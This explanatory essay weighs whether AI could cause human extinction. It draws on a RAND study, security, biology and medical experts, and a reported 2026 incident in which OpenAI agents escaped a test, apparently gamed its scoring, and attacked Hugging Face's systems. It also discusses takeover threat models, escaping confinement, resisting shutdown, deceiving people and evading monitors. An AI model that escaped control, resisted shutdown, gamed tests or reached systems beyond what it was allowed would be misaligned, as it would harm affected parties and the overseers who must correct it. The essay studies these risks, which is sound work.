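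They counted only outcomes in which everyone died. The collapse of civilisation or a disaster that killed billions didn't qualify, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. They also asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. The study therefore has little bearing on steps 1 to 4. It tests one version of steps 5 and 6, in which humanity loses its future because everyone is dead.

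The RAND report began with nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the three ways the report considered that AI might cause one: a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain control of the systems without permission. The report found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction by any of these, partly because existing safeguards are strict. However, Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) notes that the report says "at present" and warns that this could change if governments bring AI into the decision chain.

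Nuclear weapons probably can't kill everyone, whoever fires them. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. According to Vermeer, exploding all of them would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and many communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. Even if an AI had overcome the laboratory obstacles biologists point to, it would still have to find those communities and kill the people in them while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff. The team could not say that this was likely, but could not rule it out.

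Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The authors call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", in a passage quoted by The Sociable. Someone would have to produce the gases on a huge scale and hide this from international monitors, though, and the authors couldn't see what part AI would play in that.

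They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice in time;
4. the ability to keep running once nobody is left to maintain it.

Without all four it would fail. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI that has them all, perhaps without meaning to.

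The hypothesis survived only because it included the word "conclusively". Refuting it required showing that an AI could meet every requirement, and no existing AI comes close. The team did not prove the hypothesis either, since that would have required examining every possible scenario and they examined three. The *Los Angeles Times* column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) claims that the RAND researchers thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, which goes further than they did. Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

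He nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most dangerous gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research, all of which would be worth doing even if AI never threatened human existence. This is a view about step 7 and doesn't follow from the analysis of the scenarios, since someone could accept that analysis and still think that a threat RAND couldn't rule out justifies a pause.

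### Actors, capabilities and access

RAND's list resembles what security specialists call a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can do and how they would reach the target. A museum that wants to protect a painting might plan for a professional thief with good tools and a way in through the roof. It doesn't plan for a thief who can walk through walls, because no lock would stop her and thinking about her wouldn't help the museum choose between locks.

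To many security specialists, a superintelligent AI sounds like an attacker who can get past any defense. They ask which system it is, what it is connected to and who would be operating it. Safety engineers, who try to prevent accidents as well as attacks, ask for even more detail. An engineer who approves a reactor's shutdown system knows its parts and how often they fail, and her approval covers only that system in that reactor. If the machine doesn't exist yet, she has nothing to examine. Benthall (2026) similarly argues in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that a risk analysis has to specify the hazard, and that "AI" is too vague a term to do that.

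Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, applies this thinking to nuclear weapons in a CNN story that Scripps News carried in September 2026. She points out that nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", or disconnected from the public internet, and that their builders follow much stricter engineering standards than ordinary software companies. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive.

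Her example also shows that isolation can fail, since Stuxnet did get in. A person can carry malware across an air gap, knowingly or not, which is presumably why RAND's list includes persuasion and deception. But Stuxnet damaged equipment in one country's facilities, which is far short of launching the nuclear weapons of nine countries.

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CNN that "there are precious few AI people who actually know anything" about nuclear weapons, or even worry about them. He accepts that AI makes some nuclear dangers worse, but he thinks the danger still lies in the weapons. According to the same story, people generally believe nuclear weapons could kill all human life. RAND's calculations contradict this belief.

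Lin's criticism doesn't apply to every risk researcher. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge describe six ways that using AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. These are specific enough for a nuclear strategist to check, but they are routes to nuclear war, and if RAND is right, a nuclear war would leave survivors. The concrete routes that risk researchers describe often lead to a disaster short of extinction.

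Security specialists are used to opponents who respond to each other. After an attack succeeds, defenders change something, which makes the next attack harder. States also threaten retaliation to deter attacks. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, credit deterrence with preventing some deliberate attacks that were technically possible. It is less clear that deterrence would work on an AI, which has no cities to lose and might not mind being switched off if copies of it were running elsewhere.

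Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, summarising an analysis from *MIT Technology Review*, says that a defender may have to guard against many kinds of attack, while the attacker needs only one that works. This usually gives attackers a great advantage, and it is a good reason to expect AI to help criminals. But the advantage shrinks when the aim is to kill everyone, because the attacker then has to succeed everywhere, and the plan fails if people survive in even one place, such as an island that closes its harbour in time.

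Some specialists are scornful. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". He called them science fiction that appeals to a childish style of thinking and helps AI companies recruit a certain type of person. That may well explain why the arguments are popular at those companies, but true arguments can attract recruits too. In the article, he doesn't say which step of the arguments he thinks is wrong.

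### A plan that nobody can list

Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks critics who ask exactly how AI would kill everyone have misunderstood the danger. He expects AI to start improving itself without human help and then to find methods that people can't imagine. He told CNN that he worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, and not about one that takes ours.

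His point is easiest to see in games. Beginners playing a good chess program can be almost certain of losing, but they can't say which moves will beat them. If they could, they would be as good as the program. It would be silly for them to conclude that they are safe because nobody has shown them the winning sequence. In the same way, we can't conclude that a superior planner has no options just because we can't list them.

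This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it is a fair reply to anyone who treats RAND's three scenarios as a complete list. But the beginner knows he will lose because programs have beaten people in countless earlier games, and humanity has never faced a superintelligent machine. The analogy therefore illustrates what a great advantage in planning would be like, but it doesn't show how much that advantage would help outside a game.

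Greater intelligence might help an AI less in taking over the world than in playing chess. The rules of chess don't change, so a program can practise against itself millions of times under exactly the conditions it will meet. Nobody can practise taking over the world, and people who notice they are losing can change the conditions by disconnecting a network or closing a factory.

A chess program also sees the whole board, whereas an AI planning an attack might not know what an intelligence agency had discovered, or whether its supplier was an undercover police officer. Programs have beaten top professionals at poker despite hidden information, but, like chess programs, they could play as many practice games as they needed.

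The largest difference between chess and a real plan may be that the plan has to be carried out in the physical world. A rook moves as soon as a player decides to move it, but a real plan depends on materials, deliveries, machines that break and people who may not turn up, and thinking harder doesn't speed up all of these. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that knowledge of how chemical weapons work is already public. He credits laws, policing and supply controls with keeping the weapons rare.

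Chess players also start with equal forces. A strong club player would have a good chance of beating a program that started without its queen and both rooks, and an AI with no money, legal standing or body would also start at a large disadvantage. Soares in effect answers that it could acquire what it lacks. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project who used to work at Soares's institute, thinks a sufficiently clever system could trick people into doing its laboratory work, and Soares expects that robots will one day build factories and more robots. Such robots would meet RAND's fourth requirement, survival without human maintainers. CNN replies that Elon Musk, whose planned robot army Soares had in mind, has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling robots to the public.

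Xing accepts arguments like Soares's in casual conversation or perhaps a debate, but for laws and regulations he wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Regulators do need something to regulate, but it is strange to ask for a complete route to extinction. Publishing one would be irresponsible, so we shouldn't read much into the lack of a published route. It would be more sensible to ask for evidence about the separate requirements for extinction. Researchers can test whether an AI deceives people, or how well it breaks into computer systems, without knowing what it would do next.

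### Control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on these dangers, argues against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could defeat humanity without first killing everyone. A chess program likewise wins by trapping the king, often with many of its opponent's pieces still on the board. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. If an AI could frighten humanity into surrender by killing a similar share of people, it could then take as long as it liked to do whatever it wanted next.

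The Dutch ratio understates what a conqueror would need. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before the surrender, and Germany already had an army in the country to enforce its orders. An AI would need people or robots to do that. The Observatory suggests that an AI could hack banks and hire people, or spread false beliefs until few wanted to resist. This isn't absurd, since human rulers have always governed through other people too. But it is another plan with many steps, and the Observatory concedes that it is speculative.

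Still, the objection identifies a real gap in RAND's study. RAND deliberately didn't examine permanent loss of control, which step 6 counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. A commenter on the Observatory's reply defends the omission as a reasonable limit on the study's scope and asks the Observatory for at least one concrete example of a strategy that would work. That request seems fair. RAND may have answered its own question correctly without answering the one that worries most risk researchers.

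Soares's position also conflicts with the first item on RAND's list, an objective to cause extinction. He doesn't expect an AI to hate people or want them dead. He thinks an AI that didn't care about us, and had any goal that more computers would help with, would cover the world with machinery until we could no longer live here.

RAND's first requirement makes sense for the scenarios it studied, because killing the last few thousand survivors of a plague would take deliberate effort. It makes less sense for an AI that already controls most of the world's industry, because changes to the planet would kill those survivors even if the AI didn't set out to kill them. But an AI in that position has already completed step 5. Vermeer's team asked how an AI might destroy humanity while people are still in control, whereas Soares mostly describes what would happen after they lose control. Most of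 the disagreement is about how an AI would get from the first situation to the second, which neither covers in detail.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) introduced an interview with Soares by observing that the public had moved on from the subject and started using AI to plan children's birthday parties. The public began discussing it again that summer, after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

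In *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), Michael Klare, who has written about war and security for decades, takes this as evidence for the central claim of risk researchers. He now believes that a superintelligent AI would owe its makers no loyalty. He argues that it has "its own aspirations and preferences", unlike a tool such as the steam engine, and that the incident shows how such a system is likely to behave.

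Melanie Mitchell, an AI scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has followed the field for more than 40 years, thinks it is misleading to describe AI agents as rogues that break out of their cages and scheme together. In a passage quoted by a Los Angeles Times column, she blames the people "who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". The column adds that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would have prevented the attack, and concludes that humans can control AI systems if they bother to.

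Mitchell is probably right about the cause. OpenAI had told its models to hack, removed some of their restraints and relied on a barrier that failed. Klare's talk of aspirations also goes beyond the evidence, because the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

But steps 3 and 4 don't require a machine with mysterious desires. The agents gained access to another company's computers because it helped with an unrelated aim, which is some support for step 3. The support for step 4 is weaker, because the models were being tested rather than in ordinary use, and the damage was tiny compared with what Carlsmith had in mind.

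The incident is little evidence for step 5. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI owned, and as Broad and Metz note, companies can still switch off systems that go rogue. The agents also did not meet conditions on RAND's list, since they had no goal of killing anyone and could not have kept running without human maintainers.

An "ordinary containment failure" is also less reassuring than it sounds. Safety engineers treat operators as part of the system, so they count an operator's neglect of the barrier as a system failure. OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful with this test and still made the mistake. Critics of step 5 often assume that people will supervise powerful AI competently, but blaming the incident on human carelessness makes that assumption harder to defend.

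The incident also raised the question of how far such an attack might spread. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do billions of dollars of damage. Some experts told the reporters that this was far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Even if Amodei is right, the disaster would be of a size that security specialists already plan for.

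### Specialists who take the risk seriously

Not all security specialists share Guerrero-Saade's scorn. A RAND witness told lawmakers that an advanced AI might escape its confines, act beyond human control against its designers' intentions and even resist being turned off (Washington Times, 2025). The reported testimony covers much of steps 3 and 4 but does not mention extinction.

His colleagues disagree about the worst case. RAND (2024) had assessed AI for the Department of Homeland Security alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a discussion among five of its experts, Jeff Alstott said he lost sleep over smallpox being brought back by people who once couldn't have done it. Jonathan Welburn feared a collapse caused by extreme concentration of wealth, but he expected it to be temporary and therefore not existential.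 Benjamin Boudreaux described a slow catastrophe in which AI erodes the institutions and freedom of action that people need to live meaningful lives. His scenario requires neither superintelligence nor a plan, and it is closer to the loss of control in step 6 than anything in the 2025 study is.

Specialists can be hard to place on one side or the other. In 2023 Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Two days later he wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed such a risk. He compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought people should take seriously without panicking. His recent work concerns what people do with AI. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026), for example, discusses how the technology both strengthens and endangers dictators.

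Despite doubts about extinction, RAND has also prepared for rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. AI agents had escaped human control and launched a global cyberattack, and the participants had to work out what it meant and recommend a response. RAND ran the exercise four times and published the results in October 2025, nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

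## Biologists and doctors on engineered pandemics and medical evidence

RAND could not rule out that an AI might one day use engineered diseases to wipe out humanity. Biologists who think AI makes pandemics more dangerous often mean something less extreme, perhaps only that it could help someone cause an outbreak. The claim that AI could bring about a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity is much stronger, and the claim that it could kill everyone is stronger still. Forecasts about AI and biology usually concern an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. An epidemic 8,000 times as deadly could still fall short of a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament defined it, and even a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion survivors.

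The tournament gives a rough idea of how quickly agreement falls away. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives these median forecasts for genetically engineered pathogens, whether or not AI helps to make them:

| What an engineered pathogen does by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |
| Kills at least 10% within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
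| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters thought such a pathogen was hundreds of times less likely to cause extinction than to kill one person in a hundred, while the experts thought it was only about ten times less likely. But just seven experts answered the questions in the last two rows, and the organisers had recruited some of the group for their interest in existential risk, so biologists in general may well be less worried about extinction than the table suggests.

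The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected more biological attacks by 2050 than the superforecasters did, but their median forecast for attacks that kill over 100,000 people was zero. Williams suggests they may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes. They may also have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen.

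Participants wrote down their reasons only for the first row, because the organisers feared that a good discussion of the other two might help an attacker. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create. They disagreed about how hard it is to make one that is both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would use it. Armies and terrorists usually want to hurt particular people, and a disease can't be aimed at them. That wouldn't deter a group that wanted to kill everyone, but such groups are rare. Participants also credited modern medicine with making natural epidemics less deadly, and some of the same defences would work against an engineered one. To cause extinction, a pathogen would also have to reach the isolated communities that RAND's team described.

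A scientist quoted by Belshaw, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, makes the same distinction. The scientist, who has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI systems for protein design, accepts that somebody may one day do some harm with an AI-designed agent. But the scientist disputes the supposed scale of that harm, noting that a disgruntled teenager with a fertiliser bomb can do harm too. By contrast, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* presents an argument that synthetic biology is the biggest extinction risk after superintelligent AI. The argument assumes a plague that spreads easily and kills everyone who catches it, a combination that biologists doubt anyone can achieve.

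Some biologists, including the geneticist George Church, do see a worse threat in "mirror" organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Our immune systems might fail to recognise them. These organisms may be more than ten years away, though AI could speed up their development.

A virologist's expertise also covers only part of the question, because knowing exactly what a virus can do may give no special insight into whether an AI would want to release one. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, treats faster progress in bioscience and the loss of control over a superhuman system as separate dangers from AI, and it links extinction most directly to the loss of control.

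### What biosecurity experts forecast

Most of the evidence about what biologists expect from AI concerns outbreaks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

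The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out what has gone wrong in an experiment. Superforecasters gave similar answers. But in the earlier tournament, the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens had differed by a factor of about a hundred.

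Experts can probably agree more easily on the question about epidemics because it will be settled within a few years and requires no opinion about what a superintelligent machine would want. If the risk stayed at 1.5 percent a year for 75 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about two in three. A biologist could therefore be alarmed, and expect an epidemic in her grandchildren's lifetime, but still consider extinction very unlikely.

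The experts were optimistic about safeguards. They put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, but at only 0.4 percent if two measures were also in place. AI companies would keep their models private and stop users from getting around the built-in refusals, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase in risk. People broadly know how to do these things, whereas nobody is sure how to align a superhuman AI. That may be why someone who takes the biological danger seriously can favour screening DNA orders over halting AI development.

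*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures by another method. In its model, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also does well in a further study of whether attackers could carry out their plans. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist then rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those numbers imply roughly two million deaths in a typical epidemic, about 1/400 of the deaths in the tournament's catastrophe.

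Both groups in the Institute's study underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists. Most participants thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after they answered. Seth Donoughe, who co-wrote the research, told TIME, in a report carried by Wish Pittsburgh, that the expertise needed to cause a pandemic "could become accessible to many, many more people".

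If we took the experts' answers literally, the yearly risk should have been 1.5 percent from then on. But when the Institute later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, their median answer was again 0.3 percent, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The two groups were not identical, and the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which if anything should have raised the estimate. Perhaps people who imagine an AI passing a hard test also imagine everything else such an AI could do, and are less impressed when a real one passes.

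The samples are also small and may be biased. *We don't know how concerned experts are* points out that the Institute invited about 1,500 experts to the 2025 study and only 46 finished it, possibly because it took between 5 and 15 hours. Experts willing to spend that long on a survey about AI and epidemics may be unusually worried about them. The post describes a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues as better. Its respondents were slightly more concerned about natural pathogens than engineered ones, but only 13 people took part. A reader suggests asking virologists narrower questions, such as whether a beginner could carry out key laboratory techniques. Researchers had already used a better method, watching beginners attempt these techniques.

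### Novices in a laboratory

In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed studies of the risk and found them immature and often speculative. Many measured only whether AI could answer questions or help people write plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of what people could do at a laboratory bench.

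The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet without AI, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025 with their biological safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone for four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Three of their five tasks together represented the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus and simplified some of the work.

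Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial could also have missed a fairly large benefit. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

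Some results suggest that AI helped modestly. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them learned to keep human cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55 percent of those without it. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggests that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though that estimate is also very uncertain.

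Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits a common argument among biologists that laboratory work depends on skills people pick up by watching and doing. But the trial also weakened that argument a little, because more than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher.

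Before the results came out, the Institute's 77 forecasters predicted, at the median, that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, at 16 percent, though the groups were small and this ranking could be due to chance. The virologists still overestimated what beginners could do with AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

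After the Institute told the forecasters the results, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the estimates moved closer together. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would estimate if a repeat of the trial found that AI users succeeded five times as often as the others. The median rose to 0.7 percent. It reached only 1.3 percent even if half of all participants succeeded, presumably because an attacker needs materials and a motive as well as skill. The debate about extinction has no similar experiment whose result both sides would accept as a reason to change their estimates.

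The trial doesn't show how dangerous AI is now, because it used models from mid-2025. Newer ones are much more capable, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial also tested only beginners, and AI might help trained scientists in quite different ways. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes an American intelligence assessment that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the ability to produce and use traditional biological weapons. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in other respects, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies or avoid the police.

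Axios also quotes Ashish Jha, the doctor who coordinated the White House's Covid response. He grants that there are many barriers to making a biological weapon but asks how likely it is that none of the people now working on such things will succeed in the next five years. This is a good question because many small chances can add up to a large one. For example, if 1,000 people each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But this reasoning gives much less support to claims about extinction, because more attempts make a success more likely without making any one success more harmful.

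### Designing a virus and making one

Eric Xing, the machine learning professor who asked for a chain of physical evidence, also has a doctorate in microbiology. In the CNN story carried by Scripps News, he compares making a virus to building with Lego without the instructions. Somebody has to put the pieces together in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin everything. He argues that if a good design were enough, developing drugs would be easy.

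Thomas Larsen, who thinks an AI could trick people into doing its laboratory work, replies that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Nate Soares suggests that an AI could use an automated laboratory instead of people. Either approach would let the AI run experiments, but they would still fail much of the time. Each failure would use up days and supplies, and would give any people involved another chance to wonder what they were making. An AI with enough automated laboratories could run many experiments at once and learn from the failures, so Xing's argument gives more reason to think the work would be slow and hard to hide than to think it would be impossible.

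The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a weapon doesn't have to be safe. Most substances that affect the body are ruled out as drugs because a drug has to cure people without hurting them.

Biologists also differ from AI researchers on how fast the tools are improving. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a new protein-design program about ten times as fast as its predecessor, but the experts consulted saw a period of refinement rather than fundamental change. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* predicts that AI will not replace biological judgement "in the next decades". That is a confident forecast, given how early o3 matched the virologists. It may hold for the judgement needed to run a laboratory, but seems less likely to hold for judgement that experts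 can write down.

### A physicist examines the nanobots

Some risk researchers think an AI could kill people without using ordinary biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has described "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that would copy themselves using sunlight and air, drift around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligent AI could do. The computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated whether anyone could build such machines.

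*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) traces the phrase to Yudkowsky but also describes real research on the idea behind it. In the early 2000s, a small group of scientists planned to build diamond-like structures by placing atoms one at a time. By 2030, they hoped to have commercial factories on this scale that could copy themselves.

The first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. At that scale a tool can't just let go of what it holds. titotal compares the job to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In one set of simulations, the better of two tools pulled the atoms back off four times out of five. A later paper claimed the tool worked every time, which he finds hard to believe.

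Only one team tried it in a laboratory. Its leader, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, had joined the project after publishing a detailed critique of it. He told titotal that ten months of work had produced a few blurred images of a diamond surface. Without sharp images, the team could not have checked whether the atoms were in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. Research on the diamond version had mostly stopped by 2013.

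Moriarty's account illustrates what a specialist can add. The theorists had spent years on the best shape for the tool, but the project stalled because the surface and the microscope's tip were so hard to prepare. An outsider reading the theorists' papers would have had no reason to expect that.

Critics of the copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* on the forum LessWrong complained that none of this was relevant to the real disagreement. titotal answered that he had examined one proposed method and had never claimed to refute AI risk as a whole. The failure of one underfunded team doesn't tell us what a far better scientist could achieve, perhaps with another material. But Yudkowsky had presented the nanobots as the least we should expect from a superintelligence, and that claim requires good reason to think they are possible. Anyone who believes, like Soares, that we don't need to know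 the method will still accept the conclusion after giving up this example.

### What doctors count as evidence

Doctors learn to distrust arguments that rest on a chain of plausible steps. They grade evidence by how well the method behind it limits error. Expert opinion and reasoning about how the body should respond rank low, studies that observe patients rank higher, and randomised trials rank near the top.

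Doctors learned this partly from their mistakes. In the 1980s many gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large randomised trial later found that patients who took them were more likely to die than patients who took a placebo.

The seven steps may remind a doctor of the reasoning behind those drugs, since respected people find each step plausible but nobody has observed the outcome. The novice trial is a milder example of the same problem. Most forecasters expected AI to help beginners a great deal because it had done very well on a written test, but it seems to have helped them only a little. Parry and colleagues call randomised trials the gold standard for measuring cause and effect.

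By this standard, the evidence for extinction from AI gets a very low grade. But a low grade only means that we should have little confidence in the estimate, which may be too low as easily as too high. Nobody can run a randomised trial of human extinction. In 2003 the *BMJ* published a spoof review that made fun of the medical profession's reliance on such trials by complaining that nobody had tested parachutes in one. The joke works because we have seen what happens to people who fall without a parachute, but we have no such experience with AI.

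Doctors also have reason to doubt how much intelligence can achieve alone. Moderna's scientists designed their Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. A superhuman designer could have saved at most those few days, because testing the vaccine and learning to make enough of it took the rest of the year. Researchers generally have to wait five years to learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that time. AI could help them choose better drugs to test, and so waste fewer trials, but human bodies are too complicated and varied for anyone to calculate the results beforehand.

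This is a bottleneck of the kind economists describe, and it is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases. It is less reassuring about pandemics, because clinical trials delay people who follow the rules, including vaccine makers, while an attacker wouldn't wait for regulatory approval. An attacker who skips testing would, however, have to release something without knowing how it will behave in billions of different people. That uncertainty may be acceptable to someone who wants to cause an outbreak, but much less so to someone who wants to kill everybody.

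### Doctors who accept the risk

Other doctors think the profession should act without waiting for better evidence. In a 2023 *BMJ Global Health* paper, *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues wrote that self-improving artificial general intelligence could threaten humanity, and they backed calls for a moratorium on developing it. They also discussed weapons and the loss of human work. In a press release from BMJ Group (2023), they called for stronger democratic institutions and more openness from the companies and armed forces that develop AI. Like some of RAND's recommendations, much of this would be useful even if AI did not threaten human existence.

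McCoy and colleagues ask doctors for "evidence-based advocacy" based on the precautionary principle, the idea that people shouldn't wait for proof before guarding against a harm that might be severe and irreversible. Doctors have long campaigned against nuclear war on much the same grounds. But they know what nuclear weapons do to a city, and the principle gives little guidance on how plausible an unprecedented danger has to be before we act on it. Delaying AI can also do harm, because patients may die waiting for treatments it would have helped to find.

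Still, medicine's own rules partly support the cautious side. A company must show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, and regulators don't accept the argument that nobody has proved it dangerous. If AI developers had to meet the same standard, the lack of good evidence about advanced AI would count against them. But while a drug company can run a trial and pass it, no trial could show that a superhuman AI will never cause human extinction, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a permanent ban.

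A few other medical writers have discussed the existential risks of AI. Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, treats these risks as a reason for people in global health to get involved in AI's development. Richard Armitage, a general practitioner in Nottingham, covers deliberate misuse and the threat to humanity's survival in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025). These writers mostly apply arguments from AI research to medicine and don't offer new medical evidence of the danger, and their articles count as expert opinion under medicine's system for grading evidence.

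It is hard to say how many of their colleagues agree, because nobody seems to have published a survey of clinicians on the question or a detailed reply to McCoy and colleagues in a medical journal. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial general intelligence*, complains that health professionals have paid almost no attention to the threat. If he is right, most doctors have never considered the case for existential risk, so they haven't rejected it.

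## The 2026 dispute over a 10 percent chance of extinction

Millions of people first heard of p(doom) because of a post on X. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by about 2030. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before he could keep any of his shares. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save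 us from AI destruction?* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He later said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about what would happen once AI began improving itself. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure was his personal view, not the company's. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" within a few years, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

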